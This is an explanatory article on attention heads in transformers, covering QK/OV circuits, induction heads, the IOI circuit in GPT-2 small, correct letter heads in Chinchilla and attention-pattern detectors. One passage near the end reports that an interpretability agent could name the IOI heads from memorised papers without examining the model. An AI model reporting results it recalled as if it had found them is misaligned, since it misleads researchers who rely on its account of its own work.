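# Functional roles of attention heads, and heads that have more than one

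## What an attention head computes and what a role label claims

An attention head is a component of transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models. At each word in a text, the head gives a weight to every word so far and copies information from the heavily weighted words to the current one. Even a fairly small open model like Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public browser for more than 36,000 heads from 37 models.

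Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, have named some of these heads for their roles. An "induction head" continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and a "name mover" copies a person's name to the position where it is needed. A head with such a name may also have other roles, and it may not perform the named one on every input.

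### From text to prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer may treat " Ralph" with a space in front as one token but break "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph into "R" and "alph". The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through its layers.

Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds something to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process information within one position, from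 attention layers, which move information between positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them out with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. This is why it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed to a prediction. (Real models also rescale the vectors between layers, so the sum is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as fixed.)

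### The two steps of a head

Call the residual stream vector at position j x_j. Each head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, whose values come from training. To work out what to add at position i, the head computes a query W_Q x_i from the current token and a key W_K x_j from every token up to and including the current one. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

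$$A_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here d_h is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root only rescales the scores, and Elhage and colleagues leave out this step. The full table of weights, A, is the attention pattern.

In the second step the head takes a value W_V x_j from each of those tokens, averages the values using the weights, and sends the result through the output matrix:

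$$\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The head adds out_i to the residual stream at position i. Its internal vectors often have 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each head therefore reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream.

An invented head, L5H3 (layer 5, head 3), computes its output at the last token of the three-token text "Japan pays in", where the model has to predict the next token. To keep the arithmetic small, every vector has two numbers and the scores are not scaled. The query at "in" is (2, 1), and the keys are (1, 0) for "Japan", (0, 0) for "pays" and (0, 1) for "in". The scores are then 2, 0 and 1. Exponentiating them gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each of these by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights.

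| Token | Score | Weight | Vector after W_V and W_O | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) | (2.66, 0) |
| pays | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.18) |
| in | 1 | 0.245 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.24) |

The head adds the sum of the last column, (2.66, −0.06), to the residual stream at "in". If the stream held (1, 1) before, it now holds (3.66, 0.94), and most of the change came from "Japan".

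### QK and OV circuits

Elhage and colleagues showed that the two steps can be separated. The product of the query and key matrices, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, is called the QK circuit and determines how much each token attends to each other token. The product W_OV = W_O W_V is called the OV circuit and determines what a token contributes once the head attends to it. In the example, the QK circuit produced the score and weight columns, and the OV circuit produced the vectors next to them. Changing either matrix would not affect the other's columns.

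The current token can change how much a head copies from an earlier token, but not what it copies. Elhage and colleagues give an example from a one-layer model. If a single head attends back to "keep" and makes "mind" more likely in "keep … in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep … at bay", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because what it writes depends only on "keep". They call these errors bugs and found them often.

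In deeper layers, the vector at "Japan" no longer stands for that word only, because earlier layers have added to it. A head may therefore attend to a position because of something another head put there. Induction heads, for example, depend on an earlier head that copies information about each token to the position after it. Someone who looked only at the earlier head's attention pattern would see it attend to the previous token but couldn't tell what that was for.

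Attention weights also mislead when a head has nothing to do. The weights have to sum to one, so many heads put the spare weight on an attention sink, often the first token, whose value vector is small. If we add a start-of-text marker to the example, with a score of 5 and a vector of (0, 0) after the OV circuit, the marker takes 93% of the attention. The first number of the head's write falls from 2.66 to 0.19, so the head is almost switched off. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than deleting the head, at the layers tested. A large weight on the first token is therefore poor evidence that the head uses information from that token.

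### Four ways to look at what a head does

Ablating a head means replacing its output with zeros or an average to see how the model's behavior changes. Replacing L5H3's output with zeros would remove (2.66, −0.06) from the residual stream. Zeros can push a model into states it never reaches on real text, which is one reason many researchers prefer an average. Ablation can show that a head matters without showing what it does, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) stresses this limit for heads with several functions.

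Activation patching replaces a head's output on one input with its output on another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then on "The Colosseum is in", then on the Colosseum prompt again with one activation swapped in from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. What patching locates depends on the choice of prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model stores the language (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

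Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix to measure how much the head directly raises or lowers each next token's logit. If the unembedding vector for "yen" is (1, 0) and the one for "euro" is (−1, 0), L5H3 adds 2.66 to the logit of "yen" and subtracts 2.66 from that of "euro". In a real example from *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a model places digits in a grid, and one head lowers the logit of a digit already present in a column and raises it if the digit is absent. Because the method measures only direct effects on the logits, it shows little or no effect for a head that matters because later layers use its output, such as the earlier head on which induction heads depend.

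The last method needs no text. A researcher projects the head's weights onto the vocabulary by multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other. This gives a table of how much attending to each source token would raise or lower the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has roughly 2.5 billion entries, so in practice researchers search it for the largest ones. The table doesn't show how often the head attends to each token in actual text.

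### What a role label asserts

Suppose a researcher calls L5H3 a "currency head". The label is short, but it makes four claims:

1. The head attends from the current token to the name of a country. This is a claim about the QK circuit and the attention pattern.
2. It writes information about that country's currency, which is a claim about the OV circuit.
3. The write makes the right currency more likely as the next token, and the model does worse without it.
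4. All this holds over some range of inputs.

People usually leave the fourth claim unstated, and a label with no stated range seems to apply to all inputs, which the evidence seldom supports. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results give no information about behaviour on prompts outside the experiment.

The first claim can be doubtful too. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorts the attention of every head in Mistral-7B into twelve operations, such as "attend to the previous token". Excluding attention sinks, the median head's most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of its attention. I would not read that as proof that most heads lack a role, because most of the operations are defined by distance, so a head that attended to country names wherever they appeared would also be classified as a mixture.

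Suppose the researcher tests L5H3 on 200 prompts of the form "Japan pays in", "Mexico pays in" and "Britain pays in". On all of them, the head attends mostly to the country and raises the logit of the right currency. When the head is ablated, many of the model's correct answers become wrong. Every part of the label is true for these 200 prompts.

Then the researcher collects 1,000 passages of ordinary text where the head's output is large. In 30 of them, the text goes on to name a currency. In another 570, the head attends to a country and raises the logits of related words, including the country's capital, language, people and currency. In the last 400, no country appears. The current token is the second piece of a split word, and the head attends to the first piece and raises the logits of likely endings.

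The test prompts could not have revealed any of this. A currency was the only sensible next word, so the tests never showed that the head was raising "Tokyo" as well as "yen", and none of the prompts contained a split word. The country was also always two tokens back, so a head that attended to whatever was in that position would have produced the same attention pattern.

The 570 passages call for a wider label, perhaps "country associations", which would include the currency cases. Widening the label doesn't work for the 400, because no meaningful label covers both countries and the ends of split words. Both situations occur in real models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, and concluded that behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One head had several unrelated behaviours. Another, known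 for picking answers to multiple-choice questions, seemed to be doing something broader that included this task, though they were not fully convinced.

### Polysemantic and monosemantic heads

A polysemantic head has several unrelated roles, and a monosemantic head has one. L5H3 is polysemantic because its role with split words is unrelated to its role with capitals and languages. The classification depends on what counts as unrelated, and two researchers with the same 1,000 passages could reasonably disagree about whether "capital" and "currency" are one role or two.

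Polysemanticity is a property of a single head, which a researcher can find by looking at what that head does, whereas attention head superposition is a hypothesis about the whole model. It holds that the model performs more attention operations than it has heads by spreading the operations across them.

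## Labels found by tracing a single task

Most of the well-known role labels came from experiments that each used one narrow kind of prompt. Researchers chose something a model does reliably, wrote many prompts where that behaviour gives the right answer, and traced which heads the model used. The invented head L5H3 got its "currency head" label this way.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found the first induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLP layers. In a sequence of the form [A][B] … [A], an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the logit of B.

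Suppose a text contains an unusual name, "Zorvan", which the tokenizer splits into "Zor" and "van". The text so far is "Zorvan met Li. Zor", and the best next token is "van". The difficulty is that nothing about "van" itself marks it as the right place to attend. What matters is the token before it, so the model needs two heads in different layers:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token. The residual stream at "van" now holds a trace of "Zor", and the stream at "met" holds a trace of "van".
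2. In the second layer, at the second "Zor", the induction head's query encodes "Zor". Its keys are computed from the traces and not from the tokens themselves, so the key at "van" matches.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies. Attending to "van" raises the logit of "van".

As an invented example of step 2, suppose a match scores 5, a start-of-text marker scores 2 and every other token scores 0. At the second "Zor", softmax puts 92% of the attention on "van". At "Li", which has not occurred before, nothing matches and the marker gets 65%. Elhage and colleagues found that an induction head in their model also attends to the first token, and does nothing, when it finds no earlier occurrence.

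They call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the later head's keys read what the earlier head wrote. A one-layer model can't compose heads this way. Its heads also copy a lot, but they pick tokens that could plausibly come next, without using what followed the current token earlier in the text.

To test the idea, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Statistics about which words follow which don't help there, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights for signs of copying. A matrix that copies tends to have positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. Every induction head in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues both in its OV circuit and in the part of its QK circuit that uses the previous-token head.

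Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by behaviour in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, because weights are much harder to read in larger models with MLP layers. A head counts as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Later researchers turned prefix matching into a numerical induction score.

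The definition of an induction head doesn't specify a mechanism, and there is more than one. In GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism that uses positions. An earlier head attends from the second "Zor" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

Nor does the definition rule out other roles. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues picked out three heads that all pass the random-token test:

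| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score | What else it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying head | 0.89 | 0.75 | Repeats names and whole sentences from earlier in a text |
| Translation head | 0.20 | 0.85 | Attends to the matching next word in an earlier sentence in another language |
| Pattern-matching head | 0.69 | 0.94 | Finds an earlier line of the same type |

To test the pattern-matching head, Olsson and colleagues wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. They suggest that translation and pattern matching may be looser versions of the induction rule, in which "similar to A" replaces "equal to A". If so, "induction head" is a correct but narrow name for these heads. The translation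 head fits least well because its copying score is low.

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads to see how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the fall in a model's prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They did not run ablations on their largest models, where the evidence is mostly correlational.

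### One sentence through GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the right answer, Mary, is the indirect object. The prompts come from 15 templates, filled in from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits is 3.56. The paper uses this logit difference as its measure throughout.

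Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted them into seven classes. The heads process the example sentence as follows.

Previous-token heads write information about the first "John" into the residual stream at "went". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first one and write its position. Induction heads instead attend to "went", because the information written there matches "John", and they also write information about the position of the first "John". The residual stream at the second "John" now marks the name as a repeat.

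The model makes its prediction at "to". S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from there to the second "John" and move the mark to "to". The mark changes the queries of the name movers, which attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy the one they attend to. They then attend to "Mary" more than to either "John", so "Mary" gets the higher logit.

### How Wang and colleagues fixed each name

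They found the heads in reverse order, starting from the output, mainly using path patching, a form of activation patching limited to one route through the model. For each head, they ran the original sentence and a counterpart with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". They then reran the original, replacing that head's output with its output from the counterpart and keeping every other head's output fixed. The change could reach the logits only directly or through MLP layers, not through later heads. If the logit difference fell, the head had been directly favouring the right name over the wrong one.

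Replacing L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 caused a large fall in the logit difference. Two more experiments led to the label "name mover". Across 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also computed a copy score from the weights. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, passed it through the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix, and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

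Wang and colleagues next used path patching to find which heads influence the name movers' queries, and identified L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. On average, these heads put about half of their attention on the second "John". When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John", so they called these four heads S-inhibition heads.

To find out what the four S-inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from a sentence in which the first two names had swapped places. This kept the subject's name right but made its position wrong, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". When they made the name wrong and kept the position right, it fell only to 1.77. S-inhibition heads therefore pass on both the subject's name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

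Wang and colleagues traced back again, from the S-inhibition heads' values, and found heads that act at the second "John". They labelled those that attend to the first "John" duplicate-token heads and those that attend to "went" induction heads. They tested these two classes, and the previous-token heads that feed the induction heads, on repeated random tokens instead of IOI prompts. L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three heads that attended most strongly to earlier copies of the current token. L5H5 and L6H9 passed both halves of the induction test, and L2H2 and L4H11 had the highest previous-token scores in the model.

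Three more heads had blurrier attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy". One of them, L0H10, counts as a duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit but doesn't show up in the random-token test. On web text it attends mostly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to an earlier copy.

The induction heads in this circuit also have a different use from those Elhage and colleagues described, which predict the next token by copying it. In IOI, the useful part of the induction heads' output is the location of the first "John", which S-inhibition heads read several layers later. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce that signal, and they list the weight checks they did not have time to do.

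### Negative and backup name movers

Path patching also found two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, whose removal made the model more confident in the right answer. They attend to names as name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of the OV circuit reversed, their copy score is 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, since confident wrong predictions incur a high loss in training. The label describes the heads' effect on IOI sentences. Later work on ordinary text renamed L10H7 a copy suppression head.

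Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss, an effect that researchers now call self-repair. They kept eight of these heads, using a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary in the appendix.

These eight heads behaved differently from one another before the knockout. Four acted much like weak name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and L11H2 attended more to the first "John". The last, L9H7, attends to the second "John", but the main text describes it as copying the name and the appendix as writing against it. The label "backup name mover" therefore describes what a head does in a damaged model and is a poor guide to what it does in an intact one.

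### Correct letter heads

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same approach on a much larger model than GPT-2 small. They used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. Their prompts were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, in six topics where the model does well. They studied how Chinchilla finds the letter that goes with the right answer, not how it knows the answer. Smaller models in the same family couldn't do this. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, while the largest did so 68% of the time.

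Direct logit attribution on 128 prompts gave 45 components, 32 of them heads, that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues then sorted the heads by where they attend, after weighting attention by the size of the value vectors so that attention sinks would not mislead them:

- Correct letter heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit.
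- Uniform heads attend about equally to all the letters.
- Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option is right.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information that is already there.

Lieberum and colleagues warn that the boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Activation patching then revealed L24H18, a head that direct logit attribution would have undervalued. It attends from the last token to the text of the correct option, and the correct letter heads use its output in their queries. Lieberum and colleagues call such heads content gatherers. Content gatherers determine where the later correct letter heads attend, much as S-inhibition heads do for name movers.

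Lieberum and colleagues also tested how widely their main label, "correct letter heads", applies, which most studies of this kind don't do. They guessed that these heads use a general notion of "the Nth item in a list". They simplified the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions each, without hurting performance on normal questions. Then they changed the prompts. New separators between the options made no significant difference. With random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads hardly attended to the numbers. So the heads rely partly on an item's place in the list and partly on the specific letters A to D.

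### The labels side by side

The table leaves out the fuzzy heads, and the first seven rows refer to GPT-2 small.

| Label | Where the head attends | What it writes | Evidence | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head (L2H2, L4H11) | To the token just before | Information about that token | Path patching into induction heads' keys; attention on random tokens | IOI sentences, repeated random tokens |
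| Induction head (L5H5, L6H9) | From a repeated token to the one that followed it before | That next token; in IOI, also the location of the earlier copy | Prefix matching and copying; path patching into S-inhibition heads' values | Repeated random tokens, IOI sentences |
| Duplicate-token head (L0H1, L3H0) | From a repeated token to its earlier copy | The earlier copy's position | Path patching; attention on random tokens | IOI sentences, repeated random tokens |
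| S-inhibition head (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10) | From the last token to the second mention of the subject | The subject's name and location | Path patching into name movers' queries; swapped names and positions | IOI sentences |
| Name mover (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0) | From the last token to the indirect object | A higher logit for the name it attends to | Path patching to the logits; copy score above 95% | IOI sentences |
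| Negative name mover (L10H7, L11H10) | From the last token to earlier names | A lower logit for the name it attends to | Path patching to the logits; negative copy score of 98% | IOI sentences |
| Backup name mover (eight heads) | Varies, mostly to earlier names | Usually a higher logit for that name | Direct effect after the name movers' removal | IOI sentences, with name movers knocked out |
| Correct letter head (L40H62 and others in Chinchilla) | From the last token to the right option's letter | A higher logit for that letter | Direct logit attribution, attention patterns, activation patching | Multiple-choice questions in six topics |

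### What the design can and cannot establish

These experiments give good causal evidence within their own task. If swapping one head's output changes the answer, and the change could reach the answer by only one route, the head contributes to the answer through that route.

The evidence that the list of heads is complete is weaker. With everything outside the 26 heads knocked out, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came even closer to the full model, so a circuit can match the model well while leaving out important heads. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst set they found produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference.

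The choice of comparison also hides some roles. The counterpart sentences have different names in the same grammatical places, so a head that signals "a person's name comes next" would do the same in both, and path patching would miss it. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately excluded a similar role. They scored each component on how much it favoured the right letter over the other three, which leaves out any head that prompts the model to answer with a letter by raising all four equally.

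The biggest gap in the evidence is how these heads behave on other text. Every right answer in the IOI prompts is a first name, and the copy score was computed only on names, so these tests cannot distinguish a head that copies names from one that copies many kinds of word. Wang and colleagues found that, on repeated random tokens, most of the name movers and backup name movers raised the logit of the token that came next, and the negative name movers lowered it. Those sequences were not built from names, so the "name" in these labels may reflect the prompts more than what the heads do.

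### Which labels lasted

The IOI classes have held up well on sentences close to the originals. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) inserted "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. A model that discarded repeated names would have no name left to choose. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time, using all 26 heads in the original circuit, most of which attended much as before.

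Some labels needed changes, though. S-inhibition heads can now act against either name, so Nainani and colleagues call them inhibition heads. One of them, L8H6, divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". L2H2 favoured whichever name came first in the sentence, which is unexpected for a previous-token head.

They also found a flaw in how researchers test a circuit on its own. On the new sentences, the isolated 26-head circuit beat the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. With everything else knocked out, only information from the second "John" could reach the duplicate-token heads, which in effect marked John as the name to avoid.

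Other methods have found many of the same roles. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) broke GPT-2 small's activations into features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few recognisable parts. The features on IOI sentences corresponded to name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous-token heads. However, the specific heads only partly match those of Wang and colleagues. The paper's S-inhibition group includes L7H6, which is not among their 26 heads.

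Later work has broadened the label "name mover" more than any other. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) read roles directly from the weights and confirmed that the three name movers copy names and the two negative name movers suppress them. It also found that each of the five implements many other relations. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) calls the corresponding heads in the larger GPT-2 medium "mover heads", which fits the evidence better, and treats part of the IOI circuit as a general procedure for copying one item from a list of options.

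The term "induction head" is still in use, but its definition has lost the copying requirement. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies these heads by prefix matching alone. It cites earlier work in which removing heads in order of their copying scores, lowest first, reduced copying almost steadily from the start. This suggests that nearly every head copies to some extent, so copying does little to distinguish induction heads. The "correct letter" label is less settled, because Luger and colleagues have raised doubts about a similar head in Claude Haiku 3.5.

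The IOI labels are now widely known. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, call the 26 heads the "canonical worked example" of finding circuits head by head, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the IOI task partly so that its results can be compared with existing circuit work. This familiarity makes the task a problematic test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that has learned the labels from published papers could report the right heads without examining GPT-2 small. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which Claude, Anthropic's model, names the paper by Wang and colleagues and lists its head classes with their roles.

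## Detecting roles from attention patterns

Wang and colleagues traced one task in GPT-2 small and labeled 26 of its 144 heads. A detector can score all 144 on one batch of text, because it needs only the attention patterns, which the model computes anyway. But it tests only one of the claims in a role label, the claim about where the head attends.

### From a role to a score

To build a detector for a role, a researcher specifies which earlier token a head with that role should attend to from each position. The detector averages a head's attention over those pairs of positions and assigns the role if the average is above a threshold.

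Repeated random tokens make the first step easy. Take a block of n different random tokens and write it out twice. Each token in the second half then has exactly one earlier copy, n places back, and the token that followed that copy is n − 1 places back. With A_ij for the weight that position i gives to position j, as before, the three usual scores are:

$$\text{previous-token score} = \frac{1}{2n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

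$$\text{duplicate-token score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n}$$

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

Wang and colleagues used blocks of 100 tokens, so their duplicate-token score is the average attention weight on the token 100 places back. The induction score covers only prefix matching. The definition by Olsson and colleagues also includes copying, which the score leaves out because copying depends on the head's output.

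In an invented example, the input is a start-of-text marker followed by the block "lamp seven moss door" written twice. The table shows where a head, L4H2, attends from each token in the second copy.

| Current token | Token after the earlier copy | Earlier copy | Previous token | Start marker | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.60 (seven) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| seven | 0.70 (moss) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
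| moss | 0.35 (door) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| door | 0.65 (lamp) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.0425 | 0.0225 | 0.325 | 0.035 |

The induction score is (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.35 + 0.65) / 4 = 0.575. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.14 on this text, so L4H2 looks like an induction head. Its duplicate-token score is only 0.04, even though the two scores measure attention to adjacent tokens.

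The induction score leaves out the first half of the text because there is nothing to match there. Averaging over the whole text would roughly halve the score of a perfect induction head.

The open-source interpretability library TransformerLens includes a module for this, `transformer_lens.head_detector`, which compares a head's attention pattern with a template, a grid with a cell for every pair of positions. It comes with templates for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, and users can supply their own. Users can also exclude attention to the start marker. In the example, the induction target gets 0.575 of the remaining 0.675, which raises L4H2's score to 0.85.

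### Several roles in one BERT head

Researchers were classifying heads by their attention patterns before induction heads were named. Much of this work was on BERT, a Google model that reads a whole passage at once, so its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The heads hypothesis* that these studies had no common standard for assigning roles. One study called a head "local" if it attended most to a neighbouring token in at least 90% of cases, but "syntactic" if it identified grammatical relations at least 10% better than a simple position-based rule. Another trained an image classifier on pictures of attention patterns. Most studies gave each head a single role.

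Pande and colleagues replaced these methods with one score. For each role, they defined a sieve S, the set of tokens that a head with the role should attend to. The local sieve is the current token and its neighbours up to about two places away, and the sieve for a grammatical relation comes from a parser. The sieve bias score compares the average weight on the sieve with the average weight on all T tokens in the input:

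$$\beta = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} A_{ij}}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. Pande and colleagues set the threshold at 3, the first whole number above the average score in their data. For each of four language tasks, they computed the scores on 1,000 inputs and gave a head a role only if a statistical test showed, at the 5% level, that its average score was above 3. The test helps prevent a few unusual inputs with very high scores from giving a head a role. One head they plot has an average above 3 but fails the test.

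The test was run separately for each role, so a head could have several. On average across the tasks, 73% of BERT's 144 heads had the delimiter role, which means attending to the special markers at the start of the input and between sentences. 9% of heads had no role. When the roles were split into nine finer ones, one head in the middle layers had eight of them. Depending on the task, between 42.1% and 88.8% of the syntactic heads were also local heads.

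That last result is weaker evidence that heads do two jobs than it might seem, because subjects and objects are often close to their verbs. In a sentence of 20 tokens, suppose a head at the verb gives 0.80 of its attention to the five tokens in the local sieve, including 0.16 to the subject. The local score is (0.80 / 5) × 20 = 3.2, and the subject score is 0.16 × 20 = 3.2, so the head passes both tests with the same attention. Pande and colleagues also give this explanation, and the local and syntactic scores in their data correlate at 0.73 to 0.85. A head with both labels therefore isn't necessarily polysemantic.

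### Where to put the threshold

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) screens models for six attention patterns: induction, previous token, duplicate token, first token, current token, and the tokens two to five places back. A head's selectivity for a pattern is its attention on the target divided by the attention the target would get from an even spread. The paper assigns each head to the class with its highest selectivity, if that is at least 30. A head needs a selectivity of 50 to count as part of a model's induction circuit, or 100 if it is a previous-token head.

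Xu's test sequences have 256 tokens, so under the printed formula, a selectivity of 50 means that about a fifth of the head's attention is on the target. That formula cannot give a score above 255 on these sequences, but Xu reports previous-token scores above a million. The code presumably divides by the attention that the head actually gave to other tokens, in which case a selectivity of 50 means that about 16% of the attention is on the target.

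The number of heads with a label depends heavily on the cut-off. In Pythia 1B, one of a family of open models built for research, Xu's results give these counts out of 128 heads:

| Cut-off for induction selectivity | Heads above it |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3 |
| 30 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 |
| The model's noise level (about 26% of heads are above it) | about 33 |

Xu measured the noise level by scoring heads on randomly chosen target positions and taking the 99th percentile of those scores. About 30 heads in this model therefore favour the induction target more than chance would explain but score too low to get the label at a threshold of 50.

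Xu chose a cut-off of 50 because removing every head above it in a different model, Pythia 410M, reduced induction performance to zero. In Pythia 1B, the three heads above 50 account for 94% of the ablation effect, so the cut-off does find the main heads. That 94% is a share of a small effect, though, because the three largest models seem to have got only 1.0% to 4.8% of the test sequences right before any ablation.

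*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds on the share of attention of 0.20 for the previous token, 0.30 for the first token and 0.15 for induction. If two of a head's scores are close after each is divided by its threshold, the head usually gets the label "diffuse" when its attention is spread widely, and otherwise takes the role with the higher score. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels.

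These shares are close to Xu's, but they are far apart as multiples of an even share (selectivity). Bayat Makou and colleagues used sequences of 21 tokens, so a head that always gave 15% of its attention to the right token would have a selectivity of about 3 on their sequences and 38 on Xu's. Selectivity scores therefore can't be compared across texts of different lengths. Plain shares can also mislead, because a head can easily reach 15% by accident in a short text.

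### How much the labels depend on the sample

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how stable their labels are. Each input consists of five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again, so the target is the right continuation. They averaged each head's attention from the last position over many such inputs in five Pythia models, with 1,088 heads in total, and repeated this with three fresh draws of words. The labels agreed across draws for 77–87% of heads, depending on the model.

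When only the random words changed, 13% to 23% of heads changed their label. The agreement is still clearly better than chance. Two sets of labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree on about 31% to 52% of heads, because "first token" and "diffuse" cover most heads in every model.

The classification also depends on how the target is defined. The induction score in this paper measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which most researchers would call a duplicate-token score. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the classification with the usual target, the token after the copy. The two versions agree on 86.9% of heads, but most of those aren't induction heads in either version. Going by the paper's percentages, the first version gives the induction label to about 27 heads, while 100 heads put more than 0.15 of their attention on the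 usual target.

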